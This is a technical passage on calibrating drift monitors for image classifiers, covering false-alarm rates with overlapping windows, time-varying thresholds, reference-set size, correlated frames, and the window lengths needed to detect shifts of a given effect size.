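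Overlap between windows makes threshold excesses cluster without changing how often a single test exceeds its threshold, because an unusual batch of clean images stays in the window for many consecutive tests. Long quiet periods separate these clusters, so the first false alarm takes longer than $1/\alpha$ tests on average. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, measured this effect for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at $\alpha = 1/1{,}000$. With a reference set of 3,000 and a window of 100, the average time to the first false alarm was 11 times longer than the intended 1,000 images. With a window of 500, it was 72 times longer.

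When false alarms are rarer than intended, the threshold is much stricter than the operator asked for, and the monitor misses shifts it could have caught. The size of the error also depends on the statistic. For moving averages of normally distributed values, with a threshold of three standard deviations, independent tests would run for an average of 741 steps before a false alarm. Simulations in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (2019) gave 1,550 steps for a window of 10 and 5,085 for a window of 50. The paper also derives a formula that matches these values to within 1%, so a builder who monitors the average of one such feature can skip the simulation.

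Sliding the window still produces more false alarms per image than testing separate windows. At $\alpha = 1/1{,}000$, separate windows of 100 images give one false alarm every 100,000 images, whereas the sliding windows in Cobb and Van Looveren's simulation gave one about every 11,000.

A constant threshold also spreads false alarms unevenly over time. The monitor cannot raise an alarm until the first window is full. The first test then has probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm. Later tests have a lower probability, because a window that differs by only one image from one that just passed will probably pass too.

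### Thresholds that vary over time

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, choose a separate threshold $h_t$ for each time step. If $S_t$ is the statistic after image $t$, each threshold has to satisfy

$$P_\infty(S_t > h_t \mid S_k \le h_k, \ldots, S_{t-1} \le h_{t-1}) = \alpha$$

The probability of a false alarm, given that none has occurred yet, is then the same at every step. Here $\alpha$ applies to each image, so an average run of 5,000 images needs $\alpha = 1/5{,}000$. The method estimates the thresholds from the $m$ reference images:

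1. Draw $m - 2k + 1$ of the reference images at random, without replacement, to serve as the reference set for one simulation.
2. Arrange the remaining $2k - 1$ images as a short stream in which nothing has changed.
3. Slide a window of $k$ images along this stream and compute the statistic at each of its $k$ positions.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for instance 25,000.
5. Set the first threshold at the value that only a share $\alpha$ of the simulated streams exceed at the first position, and discard those streams.
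6. Set the second threshold in the same way from the surviving streams at the second position, discard the streams that exceed it, and continue through all $k$ positions.

In operation, the monitor draws one reference subset of the same size and keeps it. It applies the $k$ thresholds in order, then continues to use the last one.

Drawing without replacement prevents any image from appearing in both the window and the reference set. An image is perfectly similar to itself, so shared images would make the simulated statistics too small and the thresholds too low. Cobb and colleagues compared sampling with and without replacement and found that the error from shared images was negligible with one feature and grew with the number of features.

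The thresholds settle because each window contains only the latest $k$ images. At the first test, none of the $k$ images has been in a passed test. At the second, $k - 1$ of them have been in one, which makes another pass more likely, so the threshold has to drop to keep the false-alarm probability at $\alpha$. By the $k$-th test, the newest image has been in no passed tests, the one before it in one, and so on up to $k - 1$ for the oldest. Every later window has the same pattern. Images that have left the window still have a slight indirect influence, through tests they shared with images that remain, but this hardly matters at small $\alpha$.

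The procedure works with any statistic that compares two samples. In principle this includes the shortfall $V$ from coverage-based detection, whose p-value is unreliable. With MMD, every simulation can reuse the stored kernel values, which cuts computation roughly a thousandfold for 1,000 reference images and 25,000 simulations.

A simpler alternative keeps one constant threshold but tunes it on whole simulated sequences. Bhuniya, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics*, do this for a monitor that compares the edges in recent images with those in a reference set. They smooth the reference images, add random noise back to create new normal images, and replay the overlapping windows to find a threshold that gives the intended average run length. This method can correct the average run length but not the uneven start, which returns every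 time the operator resets the monitor but should matter little if the monitor runs for months without a reset.

### How accurate the calibration is

Cobb and colleagues compared their thresholds with those of two existing methods. The B-statistic is a faster version of MMD whose constant threshold comes from a formula that is exact only in the limit of very high thresholds. LSDD-Inc uses least-squares density difference (LSDD) and takes its constant threshold from simulations of a single test. The experiments used 1,000 reference points, windows of 25 and target run lengths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. They averaged 50,000 runs without a change for each setting. The table gives the average gap between the actual and intended run lengths for data with 20 normally distributed features and data with two uniformly distributed features.

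| Method | Normal data | Uniform data |
|---|---|---|
| B-statistic | 25.3% | 20.1% |
| MMD with time-varying thresholds | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| LSDD-Inc | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| LSDD with time-varying thresholds | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On the uniform data, the B-statistic's runs were about 30% too long for a target of 128 and about 30% too short for a target of 1,024, so a builder could not correct the error with a fixed factor. In its original form, LSDD-Inc produced runs that were orders of magnitude too long, and Cobb and colleagues had to shrink its reference set to the size of the window before the experiments could finish. MMD with time-varying thresholds was better calibrated and, at equal run lengths, responded to shifts as quickly as the B-statistic.

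The method was also tested on tissue scans from three hospitals, using 32 features from an autoencoder, windows of 100 scans and a target average of 5,000 scans before a false alarm. The measured average was 4,949. When the scans switched to those of a fourth hospital, the alarm came after 53 scans on average.

These averages cover many monitors, each with a new reference set or a new autoencoder, and a single monitor can miss the target by more. With 25,000 simulations and a target of 1,024, only about 24 simulated streams lie above each threshold, so chance can move one monitor's false-alarm rate by about 20%. Seldon's *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the manual page for software that implements the method, recommends at least ten times as many simulations as the target run length. At that minimum, the error from chance is about 30%.

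### When the reference set is too small

Simulations cannot correct for an unrepresentative reference set, because the simulated windows come from the same set. For example, if the fog monitor uses windows of 100, a threshold meant to give one false alarm a month, and 1,000 reference images, the reference average has a standard error of 0.03. If that average is one standard error too low, clean windows look too high and a false alarm comes every 10 days, compared with every 100 days if it is one standard error too high. With 100,000 reference images, an error of one standard error in either direction gives a false alarm every 27 to 34 days.

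According to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026), the average over possible reference sets can hide such monitors. The average of 10 and 100 days is 55, which looks better than the intended 30, yet the operator with the 10-day monitor gets three times as many false alarms as intended. An operator can suspect this problem when false alarms start early and the same features keep moving in the same direction. Testing the same windows against a second reference set from the same period helps confirm it.

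The obvious remedy is more reference data. The guidance for the software library Alibi Detect is to use about ten times as many reference images as the target run length. At 10,000 images a day, one false alarm a month is a run length of 300,000 images. That would mean three million reference images, far too many to compare in pairs, as MMD does. Testing only one image in 100 reduces this to 30,000. If no more data exist, the builder can raise the threshold to allow for an unrepresentative reference sample. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for factory measurements taken in groups of five, and still recommends at least 100 reference groups.

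### When neighbouring frames are alike

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a window of them carries less information than the same number of independent images. If the feature's correlation is 0.5 between one image and the next, 0.25 at two steps, and so on, the variance of a window average is about three times what it would be for independent images. A threshold set to give one false alarm a month, assuming independent images, would then give about 2.5 a day.

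Shuffling images to compute a p-value hides the problem because it destroys the correlation. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* demonstrates this on simulated sequences of 120 values with the same correlation. The test searches each sequence for a change in the mean at a nominal 5% level. Shuffling blocks of consecutive values preserves some of the correlation:

| What the test shuffles | False alarms | Detection of a shift of 0.85 standard deviations |
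|---|---|---|
| Single values | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks bring the false-alarm rate down to its nominal level, but they leave few blocks to shuffle. A sequence of length 120 contains only six blocks of length 20.

A builder can check whether the images are independent enough for the threshold by replaying a normal recording through the monitor twice, once in its original order and once shuffled. If the original order produces many more alarms, the images are not independent enough.

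The simplest remedy is thinning, which means keeping only images far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that $k$ correlated observations are equivalent to about $k/(2\tau)$ independent ones, where $\tau$ is the correlation time. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the correlation time is two seconds (60 frames), a window of 1,000 frames is equivalent to about eight independent images. Keeping one frame every ten seconds discards 299 of every 300 frames, but the remaining images are almost uncorrelated.

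Block resampling uses all the frames. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that builds simulated streams by joining randomly chosen stretches of a normal recording. By default, each stretch is as long as the cube root of the recording's length. For a million video frames that is 100 frames, or about three seconds, which is too short if a parked lorry fills the view for an hour. The builder should set the length from the correlation time instead.

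Cobb and colleagues' method could similarly hold out unbroken stretches of $2k - 1$ images instead of randomly chosen images. But with windows of $k = 100$ images, a reference recording of 20,000 frames contains only about 100 non-overlapping stretches, too few to estimate a threshold that one test in 5,000 should exceed. Thinning is therefore usually more practical when alarms should be rare.

Correlation may not explain all the false alarms. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real data streams in their original order. After a correction for short-term correlation, 56% to 74% of runs still gave false alarms. Much of this remaining rate came from real changes in the streams over time. Thresholds set on the data in their original order removed the false alarms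 but left the detectors with almost no power.

### When normal conditions come in cycles

A reference set that covers day and night will differ from any window filled only at night. The monitor then raises an alarm every evening, even though the classifier has seen thousands of night images in training. Alarms that cluster at the same hours or on the same days of the week are a sign of this problem.

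Raising the threshold until the evening alarms stop is a poor solution, because the monitor can then detect only shifts larger than the difference between day and night. A window that covers a whole day-night cycle avoids this problem but slows the response. The builder can also compare each window only with reference images from the same hours, but splitting 24,000 images by hour leaves only 1,000 for each, which brings back the problems of a small reference set.

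*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the operator specify a context that may vary, such as the time of day, without splitting the images into separate groups. The test sets aside a quarter of the window's contexts. For each of these, it computes a version of MMD that gives weight mainly to images with similar contexts, and it averages the results. Ordinary shuffling would ignore differences in context between the window and the reference set, so the test first fits a model that predicts, from an image's context, the probability that the image came from the window. It then randomly reassigns images to the window or the reference set with those probabilities and recomputes the statistic to obtain a p-value.

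In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made ordinary two-sample tests badly miscalibrated, while the context-aware test kept its intended false-alarm rate. It also detected real shifts more often than a test that first picked reference images with matching contexts, especially when the window covered two separate contexts, such as early morning and late evening. The context-aware test's p-value applies to a single window, so the builder still has to choose $\alpha$ from the average run length.

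### When the mix of classes changes

Ripening fruit can bring more peccaries to a camera. If the operator regards this as normal, an alarm for it is a false alarm. The extra peccaries change the counts of predicted classes but not the features within each predicted class.

The context-aware test can use the classifier's predictions as the context. Cobb and Van Looveren tried this on ImageNet images grouped into six broad classes, filling windows with images from only some of the predicted classes. The context-aware test kept its false-alarm rate, while the test that picked matching reference images did not. The context-aware test also detected real changes in the contents of one or two classes more often than ordinary MMD, though the two did equally well when three or more classes changed.

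The test can only compare contexts that the reference set contains, so it has no fair comparison for a species that appears for the first time. The context must also be something that a fault cannot alter. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest the classifier's uncertainty as another context, but fog makes a classifier less certain. The test would then compare foggy pictures with clear pictures of hard cases and miss part of the difference. Fog can also change the predicted class, so the time of day is a safer context than either.

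## How large a window a given shift needs

Once the builder has chosen a tolerable false-alarm rate, the window has to be long enough to detect the shifts that matter. Its length depends mainly on the effect size $d$, the shift in a feature's mean divided by that feature's normal standard deviation. Halving the effect size quadruples the window, as in the fog example. A short derivation gives this rule for one feature, and versions of it hold for most of the statistics a monitor might use. Estimating $d$ is usually harder than calculating the window length from it.

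### A shift in the mean of one feature

Scale a feature so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, and suppose that a shift raises its mean to $d$ without changing its spread. The average over a window of $k$ independent images has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k}$. Let $z_\alpha$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. If the reference set is very large, the test raises an alarm when the window average exceeds $z_\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. After the shift, this happens with probability

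$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{k} - z_\alpha\right)$$

For 80% power, the expression in brackets has to equal 0.842, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.842 in 80% of cases. Writing $z_{\text{power}}$ for this number and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}}}{d}\right)^2$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and the window is $6.18/d^2$. The table gives the number of images needed for 80% power.

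| False-alarm rate | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.3$ | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per test | 25 | 69 | 155 | 619 |
| 0.001 per test | 62 | 172 | 387 | 1,546 |
| One false alarm a month | 75 | 185 | 374 | 1,218 |

The last row assumes 10,000 images a day and non-overlapping windows. Longer windows mean fewer tests a month, so each test can use a larger $\alpha$. The window therefore grows 16-fold between $d = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$ in this row, rather than the 25-fold in the other two.

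With 80% power, the monitor misses one shifted window in five, although a lasting shift can still be detected in the next window. Raising the power to 90% takes 39% more images at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 24% more at $\alpha = 0.001$. If the builder does not know which way the feature will move, the test must split $\alpha$ between the two directions, which takes 27% more images at $\alpha = 0.05$.

By the same formula, a window of 100 images tested at the 5% level has 91% power against $d = 0.3$ but only 26% against $d = 0.1$, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the smaller shift has not occurred. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends calculating the power against the smallest shift that matters in practice. If that power is below 80%, the operator should conclude nothing from a test that raises no alarm.

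### When only some of the images change

A shift may affect only some of the images in a window, as when rain falls for an hour a day or one scanner in ten is faulty. If a fraction $f$ of the images change and the feature moves by $d$ in each of them, the window average moves by only $fd$, so the window must be $1/f^2$ times as long. For $d = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the builder needs 25 images if all of them change, 99 if half do, 619 if a fifth do and 2,474 if a tenth do.

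As with the camera traps, one bad device is easier to catch when each has its own monitor. Suppose one of ten scanners develops a fault with $d = 0.5$. A single monitor needs 2,474 pooled images to detect it. Ten separate monitors can each test at $\alpha = 0.005$, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in one round of tests at about 5%. Each needs 47 images from its own scanner, or about 470 in all.

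The $1/f^2$ rule gives a somewhat too small window when damage is rare and severe, because a mixture of normal and damaged images has a larger spread than normal images alone. If a tenth of the images move by 5 standard deviations, the rule gives 25 images, but allowing for the extra spread gives about 40.

### The limit set by the reference set

With $m$ reference images, the difference between the two averages has variance $1/k + 1/m$, the same as for a window of

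$$\frac{km}{k+m}$$

images and an unlimited reference set. However long the window, this number stays below $m$. If the basic formula gives a window of $K$ images, the window actually needed is $Km/(m-K)$, and when $m$ is no larger than $K$, no window is long enough. For $d = 0.1$ and 80% power:

| Reference images | Window at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Window at $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,620 | None is long enough |
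| 2,000 | 895 | 6,810 |
| 10,000 | 659 | 1,829 |
| Unlimited | 619 | 1,546 |

Ba derives a formula of the same form for categorical data, which would include a classifier's predicted labels, and reaches the same conclusion. When the reference sample is too small to detect a given shift, the operator has to enlarge the sample before the window length can make any difference.

In simulations of a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) found that power was highest when both samples were large and about equal in size. Equal samples are best if the total number of observations is fixed. In monitoring, however, each extra window image delays the test, while an extra reference image only requires more storage and computation. With a reference set ten times as long as the window, the window needs to be only 10% longer than it would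 with unlimited reference images.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

The inverse-square rule also holds for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but with a larger constant. When a normally distributed feature shifts by a small $d$, the largest gap between the old and new distributions is about $d/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or $0.4d$. Substituting this gap for $x$ in the tail formula $2e^{-2kx^2}$ gives a p-value that shrinks roughly like $e^{-kd^2/\pi}$, compared with roughly $e^{-kd^2/2}$ for a test on the mean. Both exponents depend on $kd^2$, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs $\pi/2$ times as many images, or 57% more, to reach the same p-value.

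*Asymptotic Efficiency of the Two Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (1967) obtains the same ratio, as an efficiency of $2/\pi$ (64%), in the limit of very strict thresholds. Mood, in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, had calculated 64% for a test that compares only medians. The match makes sense because the largest gap is near the middle of the distribution. At ordinary thresholds the efficiency could be lower. Ramachandramurty (1966), in *On the Pitman Efficiency of One-sided Kolmogorov and Smirnov Tests*, shows that the one-sided test's efficiency is at least 36% when one sample is more than 40 times as large as the other. At 36% efficiency, the test would need 2.8 times as many images as a test on the mean.

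The correction for a finite reference set is the same, and altering a fraction $f$ of the images multiplies the gap by $f$. The rule fails for strong shifts because the gap cannot exceed 1. Increasing $d$ from 2 to 4 cuts the required window by a factor of four for a test on the mean, but only by a factor of about two for Kolmogorov-Smirnov.

Testing many features requires a larger window because of the Bonferroni correction. If fog moves one feature out of 1,000 by $d = 0.3$ and the monitor tests all of them at an overall significance level of 5%, it needs roughly 500 images for 80% power. A builder who knew which feature would move and in which direction could test that feature's mean with 69 images.

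The Cramér-von Mises test follows the same rule. *Detecting Weak Distribution Shifts via Displacement Interpolation* (2023) simulated a closely related test on a million values, each moved a small fraction of the way from one distribution towards another. The test went from missing the shift to detecting it reliably as that fraction passed about 1/1,000, which is one over the square root of the sample size.

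### Kernel statistics and trained scores

MMD with a wide kernel behaves much like the sum of the squared differences between the feature means. Suppose that the $q$ features are independent and scaled to standard deviation 1, and that the reference set is very large. With no shift, $k$ times this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. A shift that moves feature $j$ by $d_j$ turns this into a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right. Its noncentrality parameter measures how far:

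$$\lambda = k\sum_{j=1}^{q} d_j^2$$

The power depends only on $\lambda$, $q$ and $\alpha$, so the inverse-square rule survives. But the $\lambda$ needed for a given power grows with the number of features, roughly as $\sqrt{q}$ when $q$ is large. These are the windows for 80% power at $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Features | $\lambda$ needed | Window if one feature moves by 0.3 | Window if every feature moves by 0.3 |
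|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 88 | 88 |
| 10 | 16 | 181 | 19 |
| 100 | 41 | about 450 | 5 |
| 2,048 | 165 | about 1,830 | 1 |

The last column is too optimistic because real features are correlated. It still shows why a statistic that adds up evidence across features works well when a shift moves many features slightly and poorly when it moves only one. If one feature in 1,000 moved, this sum would need about 1,300 images, compared with about 500 for separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

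Some faster kernel statistics need a larger increase in window length as the shift weakens. *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) analyses a test on means whose computing time grows linearly with the number of images. The test's guaranteed power depends on $\sqrt{N}\sum d_j^2$ instead of $N\sum d_j^2$, where $N$ is proportional to the window length. If a weak shift halves in size, the window has to grow 16-fold to keep the same guarantee. Such a test suits a fast video stream better than a camera that takes three pictures a day.

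*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) derives the same power formula for a trained classifier as for a single feature. The classifier's score takes the place of the feature, and $d$ is the shift in the average score divided by the score's standard deviation. A better classifier gives a larger $d$. Only the images held out for testing count towards $k$, so with the usual even split between training and testing, the window has to be twice as long as the formula gives.

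### Noise level is not effect size

Builders usually describe a shift by its nominal intensity, such as a noise level, a rotation angle or a severity grade. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of corrupted photographs, grades each kind of corruption from 1 to 5. The formulas require the distance the features move, and nominal intensity can't replace it because a severity of 3 can move one feature a long way and another hardly at all.

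Kübler and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 10 (presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255) to small pictures of digits and everyday objects. They then trained the same kind of test on raw pixels and on a classifier's softmax outputs. With 10,000 images, the test on raw pixels detected the fainter noise in 80% of trials and the stronger noise in 83%, while the test on softmax outputs detected them in 3% and 13%. Since the false-alarm rate was 5%, the fainter noise had practically no effect on the softmax outputs, and even a window of 10,000 images was not enough to detect it there.

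In the raw pixels, noise ten times as strong was hardly any easier to detect. With 1,000 images, the test detected both noise levels in 63% of trials. If the effect size had also grown tenfold, the test would have needed only a hundredth as many images to detect the stronger noise. One likely reason is that the background of a handwritten digit is almost perfectly black, so even the faintest noise stands out there and more noise adds little.

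Tests can also fail to detect shifts below a certain intensity. *Budget-Constrained Bounds for Mini-Batch Estimation of Optimal Transport* (2022) rotated handwritten digits by up to 4 degrees and compared several tests based on how much one set of images must change to match another. None could distinguish rotations of up to 2 degrees from no rotation. Above 2 degrees, detection rates rose quickly for most tests but stayed low for two.

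The window needed also depends on the test statistic. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiments with aerial photographs, detection generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér-von Mises test already did well with 16. On the same shift and the same ResNet-18 features, a test based on Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected little until the windows were longer. The ranking of the methods changed with the backbone and the target collection.

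So the builder has to measure $d$. The simplest way is to take a few hundred normal images, apply the fog or noise to copies, and run both versions through the network. Each feature's effect size is its average change divided by its standard deviation on the normal images. Using the same images twice removes much of the sampling error. If the builder instead compares 500 foggy images with 500 different clear ones and gets $d = 0.3$, the standard error is about 0.06. Within one standard error of that estimate, the window needed for 80% power at $\alpha = 0.05$ ranges from 47 to 110 images.

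### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how detection improves with the number of images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. The reference images came from a set of 10,000, and the altered images from a separate test set. They drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, tested at $\alpha = 0.05$, and repeated each setting on five random splits.

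The shifts varied in kind, in intensity and in the share of images altered (10%, 50% or 100%):

- Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100.
- Geometric changes that combined rotation, displacement and zoom. The mildest used rotations of 10 degrees, the strongest 90.
- Adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to mislead a classifier.
- Removal of some or all of the images of one class, which is a label shift.
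- Two combinations of geometric and class changes. In one of them, every remaining image belonged to a single class.

Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 did best overall. The table gives the share of trials in which they detected the shift, first by intensity and then by the share of images altered.

| Test images | Small | Medium | Large | 10% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
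|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 50 | 14% | 39% | 78% | 24% | 52% | 61% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 42% | 83% | 28% | 60% | 70% |
| 500 | 36% | 57% | 92% | 44% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% | 66% | 85% | 86% |

In this table, the tests caught large shifts about half the time with 20 images, but the "large" group combines four kinds of shift, two of which also change the mix of classes. With 20 images, the tests caught the single-class combination in every trial, the other combination in 40%, strong geometric changes in 50% and strong noise in 27%. The average for the two purely visual changes is about 38%.

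The "small" group is just as mixed. With 10,000 images, the tests caught small shifts in 54% of trials overall, but the rate was 93% for small geometric changes, 70% for missing classes and 10% for small noise. The rate for each kind of shift comes from about 30 trials, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The results by share of images altered allow a rough check of the $1/f^2$ rule, which predicts that the window must be four times as long when half the images are altered as when all are, and 100 times as long when a tenth are. The detection rate was 61% with 50 images when all were altered and 60% with 200 when half were, as the rule predicts. It was 64% with 100 images when all were altered and 66% with 10,000 when a tenth were, which also fits. At lower detection rates the factor was smaller. The rate was 26% with 10 images when all were altered and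 24% with 50 when a tenth were, a factor of about five instead of 100. This is partly because the two combined shifts change much of the window whatever the nominal share, which raises the detection rate in the 10% column.

### Why averaged detection rates rise slowly

Power against any one shift rises much faster with window length than the figures in that table do. By the single-feature formula at $\alpha = 0.05$, going from 40% to 54% power takes a window 1.6 times as long, but in the "small" column the same increase took ten times as many images. If all the small shifts had the same effect size and 1,000 images gave 40% power, 10,000 images would give about 95%, even with a reference set of only 10,000.

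Averaging over shifts of different sizes explains the difference. The strongest shifts reach full power with small windows, and the weakest contribute almost nothing until windows are much larger, so average power rises slowly in between. Averaging over the three shares of altered images is enough to produce this slow rise. The next table applies the formula to one feature with $d = 0.3$ in each altered image, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a very large reference set.

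| Window | 100% altered | 50% altered | 10% altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 17% | 7% | 20% |
| 100 | 91% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 24% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 97% |

Raising the average power from 20% to 97% takes 500 times as many images, whereas a single power curve rises that much with about 20 times as many.

Text data show the same pattern. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests in 80 experiments, comparing 50 to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) from each of two classes. The median distance between the classes was 0.10. An experiment with that distance should have at least 95% power with 1,000 tokens per class, but some of the 80 had not reached full power at 10,000, and only 65% of all the tests were significant.

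A shift that doesn't affect the features also keeps the average detection rate down, however long the window is. Even when Rabanser and colleagues altered every image and used 10,000 of them, their tests missed 14% of shifts. Most of those misses were probably small and medium noise, which hardly changes the softmax outputs. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the experiments with a test trained on raw pixels, it caught every shift in that setting. Anyone extrapolating from the original figures would wrongly blame the window length instead of the features.

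Benchmark averages are a poor guide to the window for a particular shift because they depend on which shifts the researchers included. The builder can choose better windows by measuring $d$ for each fault that matters at the site and calculating a window from it.

### Predicting detection from the noncentrality parameter

The most direct evidence that such calculations work comes from robotics. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied robots that plan with a frozen world model. This is a network, no longer being trained, that predicts the features of the next camera image from those of the current image and the robot's next action. The shifts changed how the robot carried out its commands, for instance by rotating every movement by up to 45 degrees or halving its length.

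At each step, their monitor compares the predicted features with the observed ones and keeps only the part of the error that a change of this kind could produce. This leaves four numbers for movements in a plane and six for movements in space. Over a window of $n$ steps, the test statistic follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with

$$\lambda = \frac{n\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\kappa}$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the shift in units of the prediction noise, so it plays the part of $d$. The factor $\kappa$, which is at least 1, corrects for the fact that the network's errors vary more than independent noise would. It shrinks the effective number of steps, much as correlation between video frames shrinks the effective number of images. If $K$ is the number of values kept, the AUROC should be about

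$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{K+\lambda}}\right)$$

Li and colleagues tested this formula on 254 shifts in three simulated tasks. With windows of 20 steps, the measured AUROC differed from the prediction by at most 0.05. Shifts of different kinds and sizes all fell on the same curves when expressed as $\lambda$. Their nominal intensities could not be plotted together this way, because a rotation in degrees and a change in the length of a movement have no common scale. For 13 shifts on a real robot arm, the correlation between predicted and measured AUROC was 0.84.

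These shifts changed a robot's movements, not the appearance of its images, so they support the form of the rule but no particular number for a camera. A good AUROC is also easier to reach than good power. For the average of one feature, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to 24% power at $\alpha = 0.05$ and under 2% at $\alpha = 0.001$. Reaching 80% power at $\alpha = 0.05$ requires an AUROC of 0.96.

Li and colleagues also prove that a shift smaller than the ordinary variation between recording sessions is undetectable within a session, however much data the session provides. The same limit applies to a camera if the average of a feature changes from day to day because of the weather. Suppose these daily averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 when nothing is wrong, and each window falls within one day. The monitor then needs 220 images instead of 69 to have 80% power against $d = 0.3$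 at $\alpha = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, no window within a day is long enough, because the smallest shift detectable with that power is 0.39.

Windows that span several days average out some of this variation. Li and colleagues removed it on the robot arm by taking a new reference from normal operation at the start of each session. Doing the same would help a camera monitor detect a lens knocked out of focus during a session, but not one that fogs slowly, because each new reference would include the fogging so far.

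## How long detection takes after the shift begins

The sample-size rule gives the window length at which the test will probably raise an alarm once every image in the window comes from after the shift. The operator also needs to know how many images the classifier will process before that alarm. A longer window gives the test more power to detect a lasting shift, but beyond a certain length it also delays the alarm, because the new images have to outweigh more old ones.

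### Sliding windows

Take one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, and suppose that a sudden shift raises its mean to $d$. Once $s$ shifted images have entered a window of $k$, the window average has mean $sd/k$. Dividing this by the average's standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{k}$, gives the standardised signal:

$$\frac{s\,d}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad (s \le k)$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when the standardised average exceeds a threshold $h$, the signal reaches that threshold after

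$$s = \frac{h\sqrt{k}}{d}$$

images. The signal stops growing when the window is full of shifted images, so this only works if $k$ is at least $h^2/d^2$. For $h = 3.5$ and $d = 0.5$, the shortest sufficient window is 49 images.

| Window | Power of one fully shifted window | Delay in images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | No reliable alarm |
| 49 | 50% | 49 |
| 64 | 69% | 56 |
| 100 | 93% | 70 |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 140 |

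The window of 400 has the most statistical power but the longest delay. In general, the delay is the geometric mean of the window length and the shortest length sufficient to detect the shift, so a window four times that shortest length doubles the delay. A window of 25 can reach a signal of at most 2.5 standard deviations, one short of the alarm threshold, so it raises an alarm only when random variation makes up the difference.

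These delays are for the average signal, and noise makes individual alarms earlier or later. One standard deviation of noise shifts an alarm by $\sqrt{k}/d$ images, which is 20 for a window of 100 and 40 for a window of 400. With a window of 49, the average signal only just reaches the threshold, so some alarms come much later than the table shows. A window of 64 or 81 is safer and adds few images to the delay.

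The table also uses $h = 3.5$ for every window, which favours the short ones. By a standard approximation for moving averages, the average run length at that threshold is about 25,000 images for a window of 49 and 150,000 for a window of 400. Lowering the longer window's threshold to about 2.9 would equalise the run lengths and cut its delay from 140 images to about 115, which is still more than twice the short window's delay.

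The square-root rule also holds for other statistics. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance grows in proportion to $s/k$ while its critical value shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Squared MMD grows like $(s/k)^2$ while its critical value shrinks like $1/k$, so both statistics give a delay proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. In the hospital experiment by Cobb and colleagues, a test with a 100-scan window detected the shift after 53 scans on average, when only about half the window came from the new hospital. By this rule, a window of about 30 scans would have detected it faster at the same threshold.

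Theory gives a similar lower limit on window length. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a likelihood-ratio test on a moving window needs a window at least as long as the average delay of CUSUM, which accumulates evidence without a fixed window. The best length also depends on the false-alarm budget, so *Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection* (2018) searches windows of 1 to 50 separately for each average run length. In the example, raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 increases the shortest sufficient window from 49 to 81.

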